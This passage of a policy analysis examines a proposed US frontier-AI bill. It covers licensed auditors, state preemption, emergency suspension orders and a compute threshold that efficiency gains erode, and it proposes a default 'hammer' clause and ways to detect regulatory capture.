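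If the bill becomes law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules will be due at the end of June. If they are on time and the first licence takes another six months, very large developers will have until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first assessment reports will be due by the middle of 2029. If the rules are 25 months late, the average delay for the EPA's late work on toxic air pollutants, the reports will not be due until the summer of 2031.

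A developer that doesn't want an assessment therefore gains from every month of delay. Unlike the waste companies that faced a hammer provision in 1984, it has reason to ask for more study and comments.

### States would have to stop first

The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. This ban has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, even if the federal rules did not exist yet.

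*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 among the laws the bill would displace. If the bill does displace them, neither state nor federal requirements for safety frameworks would apply to large developers during the first year. A state could argue that "new" obligations are only those it adds later and that its existing law survives. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question without deferring to the Commerce Department.

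The June draft contained a partial remedy, because its ban on state laws would have expired after three years. Trahan's office said this would force Congress to stay engaged. The expiry date would also have given developers a reason to want the federal system to work, since its failure could have brought back a patchwork of state laws. The July bill has no such date.

### Licensing the auditors

To license an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The plan must describe the IVO's tests and staff qualifications, among other things. No auditor can honestly guarantee a model's safety, so a cautious official could lawfully reject every applicant. A more lenient official could approve almost any serious plan.

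The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after certain findings, including that the IVO has lost its independence, that its methods are obsolete, or that models it verified did not reach the acceptable level. In the last case, the IVO can avoid revocation by showing that it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after such a finding, but has no deadline for investigating. Before 1990, the EPA similarly avoided strict rules on toxic air pollutants by listing very few of them. If only two IVOs had licences, revoking one could leave half the largest developers without an assessor, so the Under Secretary would be tempted not to investigate.

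### When do benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

The standard for both licences and assessments is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model is likely to produce benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened, so the result may depend on which one the developer hires.

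The definition also leaves open whose benefits count and over what period. An assessor could include the developer's profits, or medical discoveries that might come twenty years later. If the Under Secretary does not settle these questions by rule, each IVO will have to settle them in its own methods.

Even with perfect estimates, the test would let developers skip cheap precautions. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would reduce the chance of catastrophe in the example from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. It would cut the expected loss by $4.5 billion, but the model would pass without it. The test also allows more danger from more useful models. Requiring developers to adopt every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents would avoid this problem, although assessors would still have to estimate the harm.

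In the 1984 waste amendments, Congress based the EPA's test on whether hazardous material would migrate from a site, which engineers could at least try to measure. The FRONTIER Act's test gives regulators less guidance and is closer to the judgements about acceptable cancer risk that delayed the EPA's work on toxic air pollutants.

The bill is also unclear about what happens when an IVO finds a model unacceptable. The developer has fourteen days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer would pay penalties for refusing access or failing to report, but the bill sets none for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". That might let the Under Secretary order a developer to fix a model, or it might only concern the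 IVO's licence. A court that applied the major questions doctrine could well require clearer wording before allowing such an order.

### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary's power to suspend models is much clearer. If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary may suspend or restrict its development, release or use inside the company. This is a prescriptive power, because the secretary decides whether to use it but must follow a detailed procedure.

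The secretary starts with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can be punished by ten years in prison.

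These limits would restrain a secretary who wanted to overreach. The secretary has to prove the case at the hearing and notify four congressional committees within three days of an order. A federal court can strike down a final order that is arbitrary. The explicit wording should also satisfy the major questions doctrine.

The bill does much less about a secretary who refuses to act. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary "may" then issue an order but has no duty to do so. The committees would receive a copy of every order, but they would not be notified when the secretary decides against issuing one.

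The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this clause had been in force when the Commerce Department sent its export letter to Anthropic, the company could have asked a court to block the restriction, provided the department had acted largely because it feared an imminent catastrophe. The clause would not have applied to a restriction based on other export concerns.

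### Who would pay

The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its current appropriation. It also authorised fees from IVOs and large developers, and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The appropriations committees could have provided less than $100 million, but they would have had a figure to start from.

The July bill does not authorise a specific sum. Large developers would pay registration fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registration. The Under Secretary would need appropriated money to write rules and license IVOs, so Congress could use limitation riders to restrict that work.

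A spending rider could do unusual damage here. If Congress barred spending on IVO licences before the Under Secretary had issued any, the assessments of very large developers would never start, while the ban on state laws would stay in force. A developer could therefore avoid both the assessments and state laws through one sentence in a spending bill. A hammer would make such a rider less attractive to industry, because blocking the office's work would trigger the statutory default.

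### Revising the bill

On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

A power to issue corrective orders would fill a gap in the July bill between an IVO's recommendation and an emergency suspension. Officials could then make a developer fix a model before the danger was imminent. The bill could also require the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary, which would let senators question a nominee about the deadlines. The president could still dismiss the Under Secretary, and a slow confirmation could leave the office without a permanent head while its first rules were due.

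Letting states keep stronger laws might matter more than either. California could then continue to enforce any stricter requirements while the federal office was late, so developers would gain less from delay. The public would have some protection, although the office would still not be forced to write its rules.

The table compares the current system with the June draft and the July bill.

| Proposal | Who decides whether to regulate | Who decides how | If officials do nothing | Money |
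|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the 2026 executive order | Nobody can impose binding rules; developers choose whether to take part | CAISI and other agencies, by agreement with developers | Developers release models without a federal review | $15 million annual appropriation for CAISI |
| Great American AI Act draft | Congress for frameworks and audits; the Commerce Secretary for further rules | CAISI, IVOs and developers | Developers still publish frameworks; states can regulate again after three years | Up to $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees |
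| FRONTIER Act: frameworks | Congress | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements; developers fill in the rest | Developers' own frameworks stand | Annual appropriations; fees cover registration only |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessments | Congress, but the duty starts only after the Under Secretary issues a licence | The Under Secretary and the IVOs | No assessments, and states still cannot require audits | Annual appropriations for licensing |
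| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, under procedures set by Congress | The model stays in use | Annual appropriations |

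## Can Congress write AI criteria that last?

AI criteria can last if they describe a danger or a type of company, but a number that measures the technology can be out of date within a year. Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties depend on such a number because they concern "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Less than five months after the bill was introduced, a leading developer disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below this threshold.

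### A threshold that can only rise

The House text lets the Under Secretary "by regulation increase" the threshold, and no clause allows a reduction. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether "an increase is warranted" and publish the decision. A successor could probably repeal a rule that raised the threshold to 10²⁷, but that would only return it to 10²⁶.

The bill lets the Under Secretary increase the computing threshold but not lower it, even though its criteria can call for a lower one. Under those criteria, the threshold should cover only the models that present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers get the same ability from less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. An Under Secretary who tried to lower it would probably lose in court, because the word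 "increase" is clear.

The bill's definitions make lowering the threshold even harder to justify. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so under a literal reading, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations cannot present a catastrophic risk, however dangerous it is. Such a model therefore cannot count as evidence that the threshold is too high.

A threshold that only rises would make sense if Congress wanted to regulate only the few most advanced models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold has to rise to keep ordinary models out. If Congress wants to regulate dangerous models, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The bill's criteria describe dangerous models, but its power to amend the threshold is better suited to regulating only the most advanced ones.

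### How fast the number ages

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits that AI companies could share. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records.

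The difference does not come from how training is counted. The bill counts the original training run and any later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the company's figure also includes this later training.

Outsiders had estimated much higher numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations multiplied by the number of active parameters (the numbers in the model used to process a given piece of text) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the LessWrong post, had assumed that one family of Claude models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. That comes to 3 × 10²⁶ operations,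 three times the threshold. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov's new guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Since a well-informed observer had wrongly placed these models above the threshold, members of Congress who chose the figure in July probably could not have known which models it covered.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The table shows how much these figures depend on the rate.

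| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Two years from now, at the sixfold rate, a developer could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations today and still stay just under the threshold. Even at the twofold rate, the law would miss models that would take four times the threshold Congress set if they were trained today.

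These figures are averages, and efficiency gains do not reach every developer at once, because companies keep their best methods secret. The largest developers use them to build stronger models as well as cheaper ones. Nesov thinks Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10²⁶ operations. But Nesov also considers a case in which the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the methods discovered since then cut that by a factor of three. Another developer with those methods could then match it with 10²⁶ operations, exactly at the threshold, and one more improvement would allow an equally capable model that the law does not cover.

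### What the law would miss

Suppose a large developer trains one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and three smaller ones with 5 × 10²⁵ each. The first makes the company a "frontier developer", so it has to register, publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and, if it is big enough, hire a licensed assessor. But the framework only has to cover frontier models, so the company could leave out the three smaller ones. It could also release them without publishing a report on any of them. If someone stole the weights of one, the bill would not require the company to tell the Under Secretary, and the Commerce Secretary could not normally suspend the model in an emergency.

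Developers often train a smaller model on a bigger model's answers, which is called distillation. The bill deals with distillation only in its rules on emergency orders. An emergency order against a frontier model also applies, unless the order provides otherwise, to any model that someone later trains largely on the frontier model's outputs. The operations used to train the bigger model probably would not count towards the smaller one's total.

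A company that never crosses the threshold would have no duties. As training becomes more efficient, more companies could build dangerous models without crossing it.

States could fill only part of this gap. The bill's ban on new state obligations applies to developers of AI models of any size. For disclosure and audits, the ban covers rules about "catastrophic risks", a term the bill ties to frontier models, so a state could argue that the ban does not cover smaller models. The ban on state rules about incident reports is broader, covering safety incidents involving any AI model. If federal law does not require a report on the stolen weights, a state might therefore be unable to require one.

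An Under Secretary could carry out this law faithfully and still miss its purpose. Two years after enactment, the Under Secretary might review the threshold, correctly find no reason to raise it, and publish that finding. By then the law could cover a smaller share of dangerous models than when it passed, even though the agency had not drifted and no new coalition had changed the bargain.

### Ways to keep a definition current

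The simplest fix is to replace "increase" with "change", so that officials can lower the threshold as well as raise it. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and it requires the European Commission to amend that threshold when technology makes this necessary. Replacing the word would give officials more discretion, and a hostile Under Secretary could still raise the threshold until it covered no models. Congress could limit this by setting a range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

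David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to a lower threshold. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's view that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. His objection is weaker when applied to lowering the FRONTIER Act's threshold, because most of that bill's duties apply only to large developers. A start-up above the threshold would mainly have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.

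**Capability tests.** Congress could instead cover any model that can do specified dangerous things, as Senator Warner's bill would. This measures what Congress cares about. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

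Before training starts, a developer can calculate how many operations it will take, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. Someone also has to choose the tests, run them and decide what counts as failing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organisation METR, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

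Pretraining loss, a simpler technical measure suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, would not solve this. It measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Radar Digital summarises Kaplan's evidence against relying on it alone. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might create new safety risks. The FRONTIER Act's count of operations, by contrast, includes that training.

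**Spending or revenue tests.** Congress could drop the compute threshold for developers above a set level of spending or revenue and cover every general-purpose model they train. Accountants can check both figures, and a large company's models would stay covered even if efficiency gains reduced the compute needed to train them. But a small company could still build a dangerous model cheaply. If a model costs $200 million to train today, a start-up could match it for about $5.6 million after two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, even if chip prices did not fall.

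**Lists that the agency may amend.** Congress could list dangerous AI abilities and let the regulator add to them. Listing abilities works better than listing models, because developers replace models every few months. A list of named dangers can last, as the drinking water list did. But an agency can also use its power to shrink a list. In the early 1980s, the EPA used its power over the hazardous waste list almost entirely to remove wastes. Congress could therefore make removal harder than addition, for example by requiring public evidence that an ability had become harmless.

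**Expiry dates.** Congress could make the definition lapse after three years to force members to revisit it. By then, sixfold annual gains would have cut the necessary computing by a factor of 216. Members might also fail to agree on a replacement, as they did when the Federal Trade Commission's authorization lapsed in 1977, which would leave the law covering nothing. Putting the expiry date on the ban on state laws, as the June draft did, would be safer because a deadlock would return power to the states.

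The table applies the remedies to two equally capable models. A large developer trains the first today with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A start-up trains the second two years later with only 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, because training efficiency has improved sixfold each year.

| Remedy | Large developer's model | Start-up's model | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way threshold | Covered if the regulator lowers the line below 5 × 10²⁵ | Covered if the regulator lowers it below 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Neither is covered |
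| Capability test | Covered if it fails the test | Covered if it fails the test | Both can escape, unless the statute makes developers test |
| Spending or revenue test | Covered | Not covered | No change |
| List of abilities | Covered if it has a listed ability | Covered if it has a listed ability | New dangers stay off the list |
| Expiry date | Not covered until Congress passes a new definition | Depends on the new definition | No change; only Congress can act |

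The most promising combination is a low compute threshold above which developers must test a model, and a capability test that determines whether the stricter duties apply. The regulator would still have to keep both up to date, and a hammer provision, which imposes a default rule if the regulator misses a deadline, could give it a reason to do so.

### An AI hammer

A clause of this kind might read:

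> By 1 July each year, the Under Secretary shall issue a rule that identifies the models this Act covers. The rule shall include every general-purpose model that, in independent tests, gives substantial help in making a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, or evades its developer's control. If the Under Secretary misses that date, or a court strikes down the rule, the following requirements apply until a valid rule takes effect. The computing threshold falls to a tenth of its previous level, and to a tenth again each following July, but never below 10²⁴ operations. A large developer must send its safety test results to the Under Secretary and the state attorneys general 60 days before it releases a new model above the threshold. This wait does not apply to a release that only fixes a safety fault. State attorneys general may enforce these requirements in court.

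If the agency is slow and misses the date in the first year, the threshold drops from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, which covers the large developer's model in the table. If it misses the second date as well, the threshold drops to 10²⁴ and covers the start-up's model. Both drops happen without action by any federal official. Rival models can appear weeks apart, so the 60-day wait would hurt large developers and give them good reason to provide the data the agency needs. A rider blocking the rule would only bring the default into force.

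An annual deadline may be too frequent for a small office, though. If the office missed the deadline every year, the default would in effect become permanent law. If it rushed to meet the deadline, a court might strike down the rule, which would also leave the default in place.

The clause works less well against a hostile agency. An Under Secretary who wanted little regulation could issue a rule on time but base it on tests that almost no model fails. Campaigners who could show that the rule harmed them in particular could argue in court that it left out models that give "substantial help" with weapons. But judges still defer to an agency's reasonable findings of fact, and the choice of tests would raise many technical questions. To give courts something much easier to check, Congress could add that once the Act covers a model, the next rule must also cover every model that does at least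 as well on the same tests.

An Under Secretary who wanted very strict regulation could miss the deadline on purpose to keep the 60-day wait in place. Developers would then have to sue to get the overdue rule. The fixed date would help their case, but the wait would continue while the court considered it.

The default could also be wrong. If efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold would be 10²⁴ operations after two missed deadlines, but matching a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would still take 2.5 × 10²⁵. The threshold would be 25 times too low, and developers would have to prepare reports on many harmless models. The Under Secretary could end this by issuing a rule.

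A worse error is possible if training computation stops being a good guide to danger. A developer might train a small model and then let it use far more computing power for each answer. The default would not cover that model, so its developer would have little reason to want the agency to finish a rule. The clause needs the capability test to cover such models, but the test only works if the agency writes the rule.

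### Can Congress write this much detail?

Congress writes detailed statutes more often than its critics think. In *The Once and Future Legislature*, Bull (2025) studied the statutes that agencies cited for their major regulations in 2014 and 2018. About half the time, Congress had given the agency at least reasonably detailed instructions. Where it had not, it often told the agency how to work out the details, for example by requiring an advisory committee.

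The study is limited evidence about Congress today. A regulation from 2018 may rest on a statute from 1970, so the results partly describe earlier Congresses. The study also omits statutes under which an agency never issued a major regulation, and bans that took effect without one. Pacific Legal Foundation, which published the study, wants courts to make Congress delegate less, and Bull argues for that too. But the central finding is modest, and the environmental statutes of the 1980s support it.

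Bull also found that Congress very rarely sets numbers that depend on technical fact-finding, such as a maximum concentration of lead in drinking water. The 1984 waste amendments were unusual in setting limits for lead and mercury, which followed California's. Bull thinks Congress should decide how much to regulate, for instance by requiring that a rule's benefits to public safety exceed its costs. Either Congress or the agency can then turn that choice into a technical standard.

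The FRONTIER Act almost reverses this division. It fixes a technical threshold, 10²⁶, that the regulator cannot lower, but leaves most of the decision about how much catastrophic risk to accept to regulators and private assessors. A technical threshold in a statute goes out of date faster than a decision about acceptable risk, because that decision depends on values that change slowly.

### What detail costs

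A detailed statute restrains officials, and it also requires members of Congress to vote in public on questions that an agency would otherwise settle with less attention, such as whether a company may release a useful model that slightly raises the chance of an epidemic. Voters can then hold those members responsible for the answer. Companies and courts also learn what the law requires before anyone breaks it. Bull hopes clearer instructions would also make regulation less partisan, because a new president's appointees would have less to reverse.

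But a precise rule can become much stricter or weaker than Congress intended. When Congress passed the Delaney Clause in 1958, its ban on additives that cause cancer affected only the amounts that laboratories could then detect. Later instruments could find far smaller traces, so the ban came to cover residues that posed almost no danger. Congress did not replace it for pesticides until 1996. The FRONTIER Act would instead become weaker as algorithms improved. As with the Delaney Clause, only Congress could fix the text.

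A detailed statute can also preserve the interests of whoever supplied the details. In 1984 the EPA's waste director sat in while the committees worked on the bill. AI companies know the most about the technology, and CAISI, which might have given Congress independent advice, lacked a permanent leader. Companies can fill that gap by drafting bills themselves, as Anthropic did. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that policymakers wanted to see the company's proposals in bill form and that the company shared the text with a few congressional offices.

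Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, put the company's business interests ahead of safety and could prevent stronger regulation later. The draft's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations is harder to judge. It would have covered more of Anthropic's own models than the FRONTIER Act would, which does not look like an attempt to escape regulation. But Sacks attacked it as a burden on start-ups, and rules that are cheap for a large company to follow can keep small rivals out. A congressional office without its own technical staff would struggle to decide which effect mattered more.

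### Anger, advocates and public support

Even if Congress can write detailed criteria, it needs a reason to do so. Shapiro and Glicksman traced the detailed EPA statutes to three conditions: members of Congress were angry at the agency, environmental groups were strong, and the public supported those groups. These conditions only partly hold for AI.

There is no AI regulator yet for Congress to be angry at. The nearest equivalent is the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June the department required the company to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Six weeks later, sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose most detailed section limits emergency orders. This fits Shapiro and Glicksman's account, because the bill is most specific where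 members had just seen officials use a power aggressively, though the timing does not prove a connection. That detail would restrain an agency that acts too readily. Congress wrote the 1984 hammers because it was angry at an agency that would not act, and nothing comparable has happened yet with AI.

The evidence on advocacy groups is more encouraging. *Politico* published Anthropic's draft on 16 October, and safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Four days later, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would change it. So advocates can embarrass a company that depends on a reputation for safety, but that is easier than getting a bill through Congress. Environmental groups in the 1980s could also sue the EPA when it missed a deadline, and the lawsuits gave Congress a record of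 the agency's failures, but the FRONTIER Act gives AI groups no such right.

Public support for AI rules is broad. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The survey does not show how many would change their vote over the issue, or whether they would support a particular threshold or a 60-day wait. In 1984, members of Congress could also point to leaking waste dumps in their own districts and to the Burford scandal, and the waste bill passed unanimously. Despite public support, none of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

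If Congress waits until a new AI regulator has failed, members will have the kind of anger that led to the 1984 amendments and a better idea of which details matter. But the EPA's first hazardous waste law was already eight years old when Congress passed those amendments. If the computing needed for a given level of AI ability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than a million in eight years.

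## How would capture or drift show up in an AI regulator?

Congress can correct an AI regulator only if its members recognise that something has gone wrong. The regulator might issue a weak rule because companies pressed for it, because the office lacked engineers, because the president ordered it, or because officials honestly judged that the danger was small. These causes need different remedies, but the text of the rule could be the same in every case.

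### What would prove capture

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since 1938. An industry usually wins contests over regulation because, as McNollgast explain, it has far more at stake than each voter does.

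Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the same to happen with AI. He thinks companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape any rules meant to constrain them. He would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury than on new AI statutes.

Stigler's theory predicts who will benefit from regulation, but it doesn't show how to tell a captured agency from one that simply agrees with the industry. Daniel Carpenter, who also studied budget signals, and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). To prove capture, an investigator has to do three things:

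- define the public interest, in terms that other people could challenge with evidence
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

A rule that pleases an industry doesn't meet this standard by itself. For example, the Federal Reserve raised its proposed cap on debit card fees after banks pressed for a higher one, so an investigator could show both a shift and industry pressure. But if the banks' figures showed that a payment cost more than the Federal Reserve had assumed, the higher cap was closer to the cost-based fee that Congress wanted. The investigator would need an independent estimate of the cost to know whether it was.

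Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry's influence makes regulation worse but still worth having. If Congress mistakes weak capture for strong capture, it might abolish an agency it should have repaired.

The hardest step in detecting capture of an AI regulator is defining the public interest. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against catastrophic risk is too vague to judge a regulator's decisions by. If a statute instead covered every model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, it would be much easier to show that the regulator had departed from it. Detailed criteria therefore help Congress detect capture as well as prevent it.

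### What researchers have found in AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked how AI companies influence policy in the United States, and counted how many interviews raised each channel:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
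| Academic capture: influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts were mainly worried that AI companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others, whereas the industries Stigler described wanted rules that kept rivals out. If the experts are right, Congress should look first for missing or weak rules, although Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's draft bill shows that people also fear barriers to start-ups. The interviews record what informed people believed when no federal AI regulator existed, so they can't show that a regulator moved away from the public interest.

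The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are likely targets for capture. This is a prediction from the general theory, but it is a useful warning because a company can ask for a safety rule out of real concern and also profit from it.

The largest dataset comes from Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They tested one version of the information problem, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information that ten federal agencies issued. They removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

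In public comments of equal length, universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Many organisations cited their own work, and 38 of the 779 commenters in that part of the study accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, and another six were trade associations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let the industry capture regulators through information.

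That conclusion is fair, but narrower than it may seem. The researchers counted only citations in the main comment and removed attached reports, where a company might put its own test results. A count of citations would also miss unpublished data, which a business can use to influence an agency. Most of the channels Wei's experts named, such as agenda-setting, operate before an agency asks for comments or away from the public record.

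The study also doesn't measure what regulators did with the evidence, because many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues cite work by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two thirds of the places where agencies cited a comment, they had made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, apparently to protect the rule in court. So a rule may discuss industry comments at length even if they had very little effect on it.

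### Signs that an outsider could check

Congress, journalists and campaign groups will rarely have enough evidence to prove capture, but they can look for signs that justify an investigation. Nearly every sign has an innocent explanation, so the table pairs each one with a comparison that makes it more informative.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator raises the compute threshold | Cheaper computing has brought harmless models above the line | Whether the models it releases from the law pass independent danger tests |
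| Rules are late | The office has too few staff or too many deadlines | Whether the rules that companies want are late too |
| Companies get waivers | A rule doesn't fit a new product | Who gets them, and how often the regulator renews them |
| Developers design or supply the tests | They know their own models best | Whether outside testers get the same results |
| Staff move between the office and AI companies | Few other people have the skills | How officials treated their past and future employers |
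| Developers pay their auditors | The law requires it | Whether developers replace auditors who criticise them |
| The regulator imposes no penalties | Companies are obeying | How many violations auditors and whistleblowers have reported |

The most useful comparison is often between decisions the industry wants and decisions it doesn't. In the early 1980s, the EPA kept removing wastes from its hazardous list but added none, although a shortage of staff would have slowed both additions and removals. Suppose an AI regulator takes 60 days to decide a developer's request for relief and 400 days to decide a complaint about a developer. Overwork doesn't explain the difference if the two kinds of case are about equally complicated.

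Waivers may become more common. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, proposed letting companies request waivers from certain federal regulations. According to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025), the government could grant these for two years at a time. A single waiver might be a sensible experiment, but if the government kept renewing it without publishing results, the company would in effect have an exemption that Congress never voted for.

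Staff moving between the regulator and industry is weaker evidence of capture than people tend to assume. Officials who hope for an industry job may go easy on a future employer, but they may also want to show how good they are at their work. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left for firms defending clients against the commission had generally pursued their cases harder. An AI regulator that refused to hire from industry would also struggle to find anyone who had trained a large model.

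The FRONTIER Act has the companies being audited pay their auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked afterwards. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

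Congress could copy this by having the regulator collect a fee from developers and assign the auditors itself. With only two or three licensed auditors, random assignment would help less, because each would expect to audit the same developers again. Payment from a common fund and surprise rechecks would still help.

Several of these comparisons need records that the regulator might never publish. Outsiders can count missed deadlines from the statute and the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. But they can't compare violations with penalties if the audit reports are secret, or compare test results if only the developer has run the test. Congress would have to require publication in the statute, or at least require the regulator to send these records to congressional committees.

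### Signs of overreach

A regulator can also exceed its mandate. It might impose duties that aren't in the statute, treat its advice as binding, or stretch a definition to cover people Congress meant to leave alone.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials do this through its rules on modified models. If the Under Secretary decided that every weekly update to a model was a "major" change, developers would have to publish a new report each week, even though the statute had not changed. The rule might look like a technical detail.

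Guidance is harder to judge. Dickinson argues that as rulemaking has become slower and riskier in court, agencies have turned to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less open and less accountable. In 2019 and 2020, GAO decided that some of the Federal Reserve's supervisory letters, a form of guidance, were really rules because they set expectations that shaped how banks ran themselves. An outsider can test whether an AI regulator's guidance works the same way by checking whether officials cite it when they threaten a penalty, and whether any company has ignored it without consequences.

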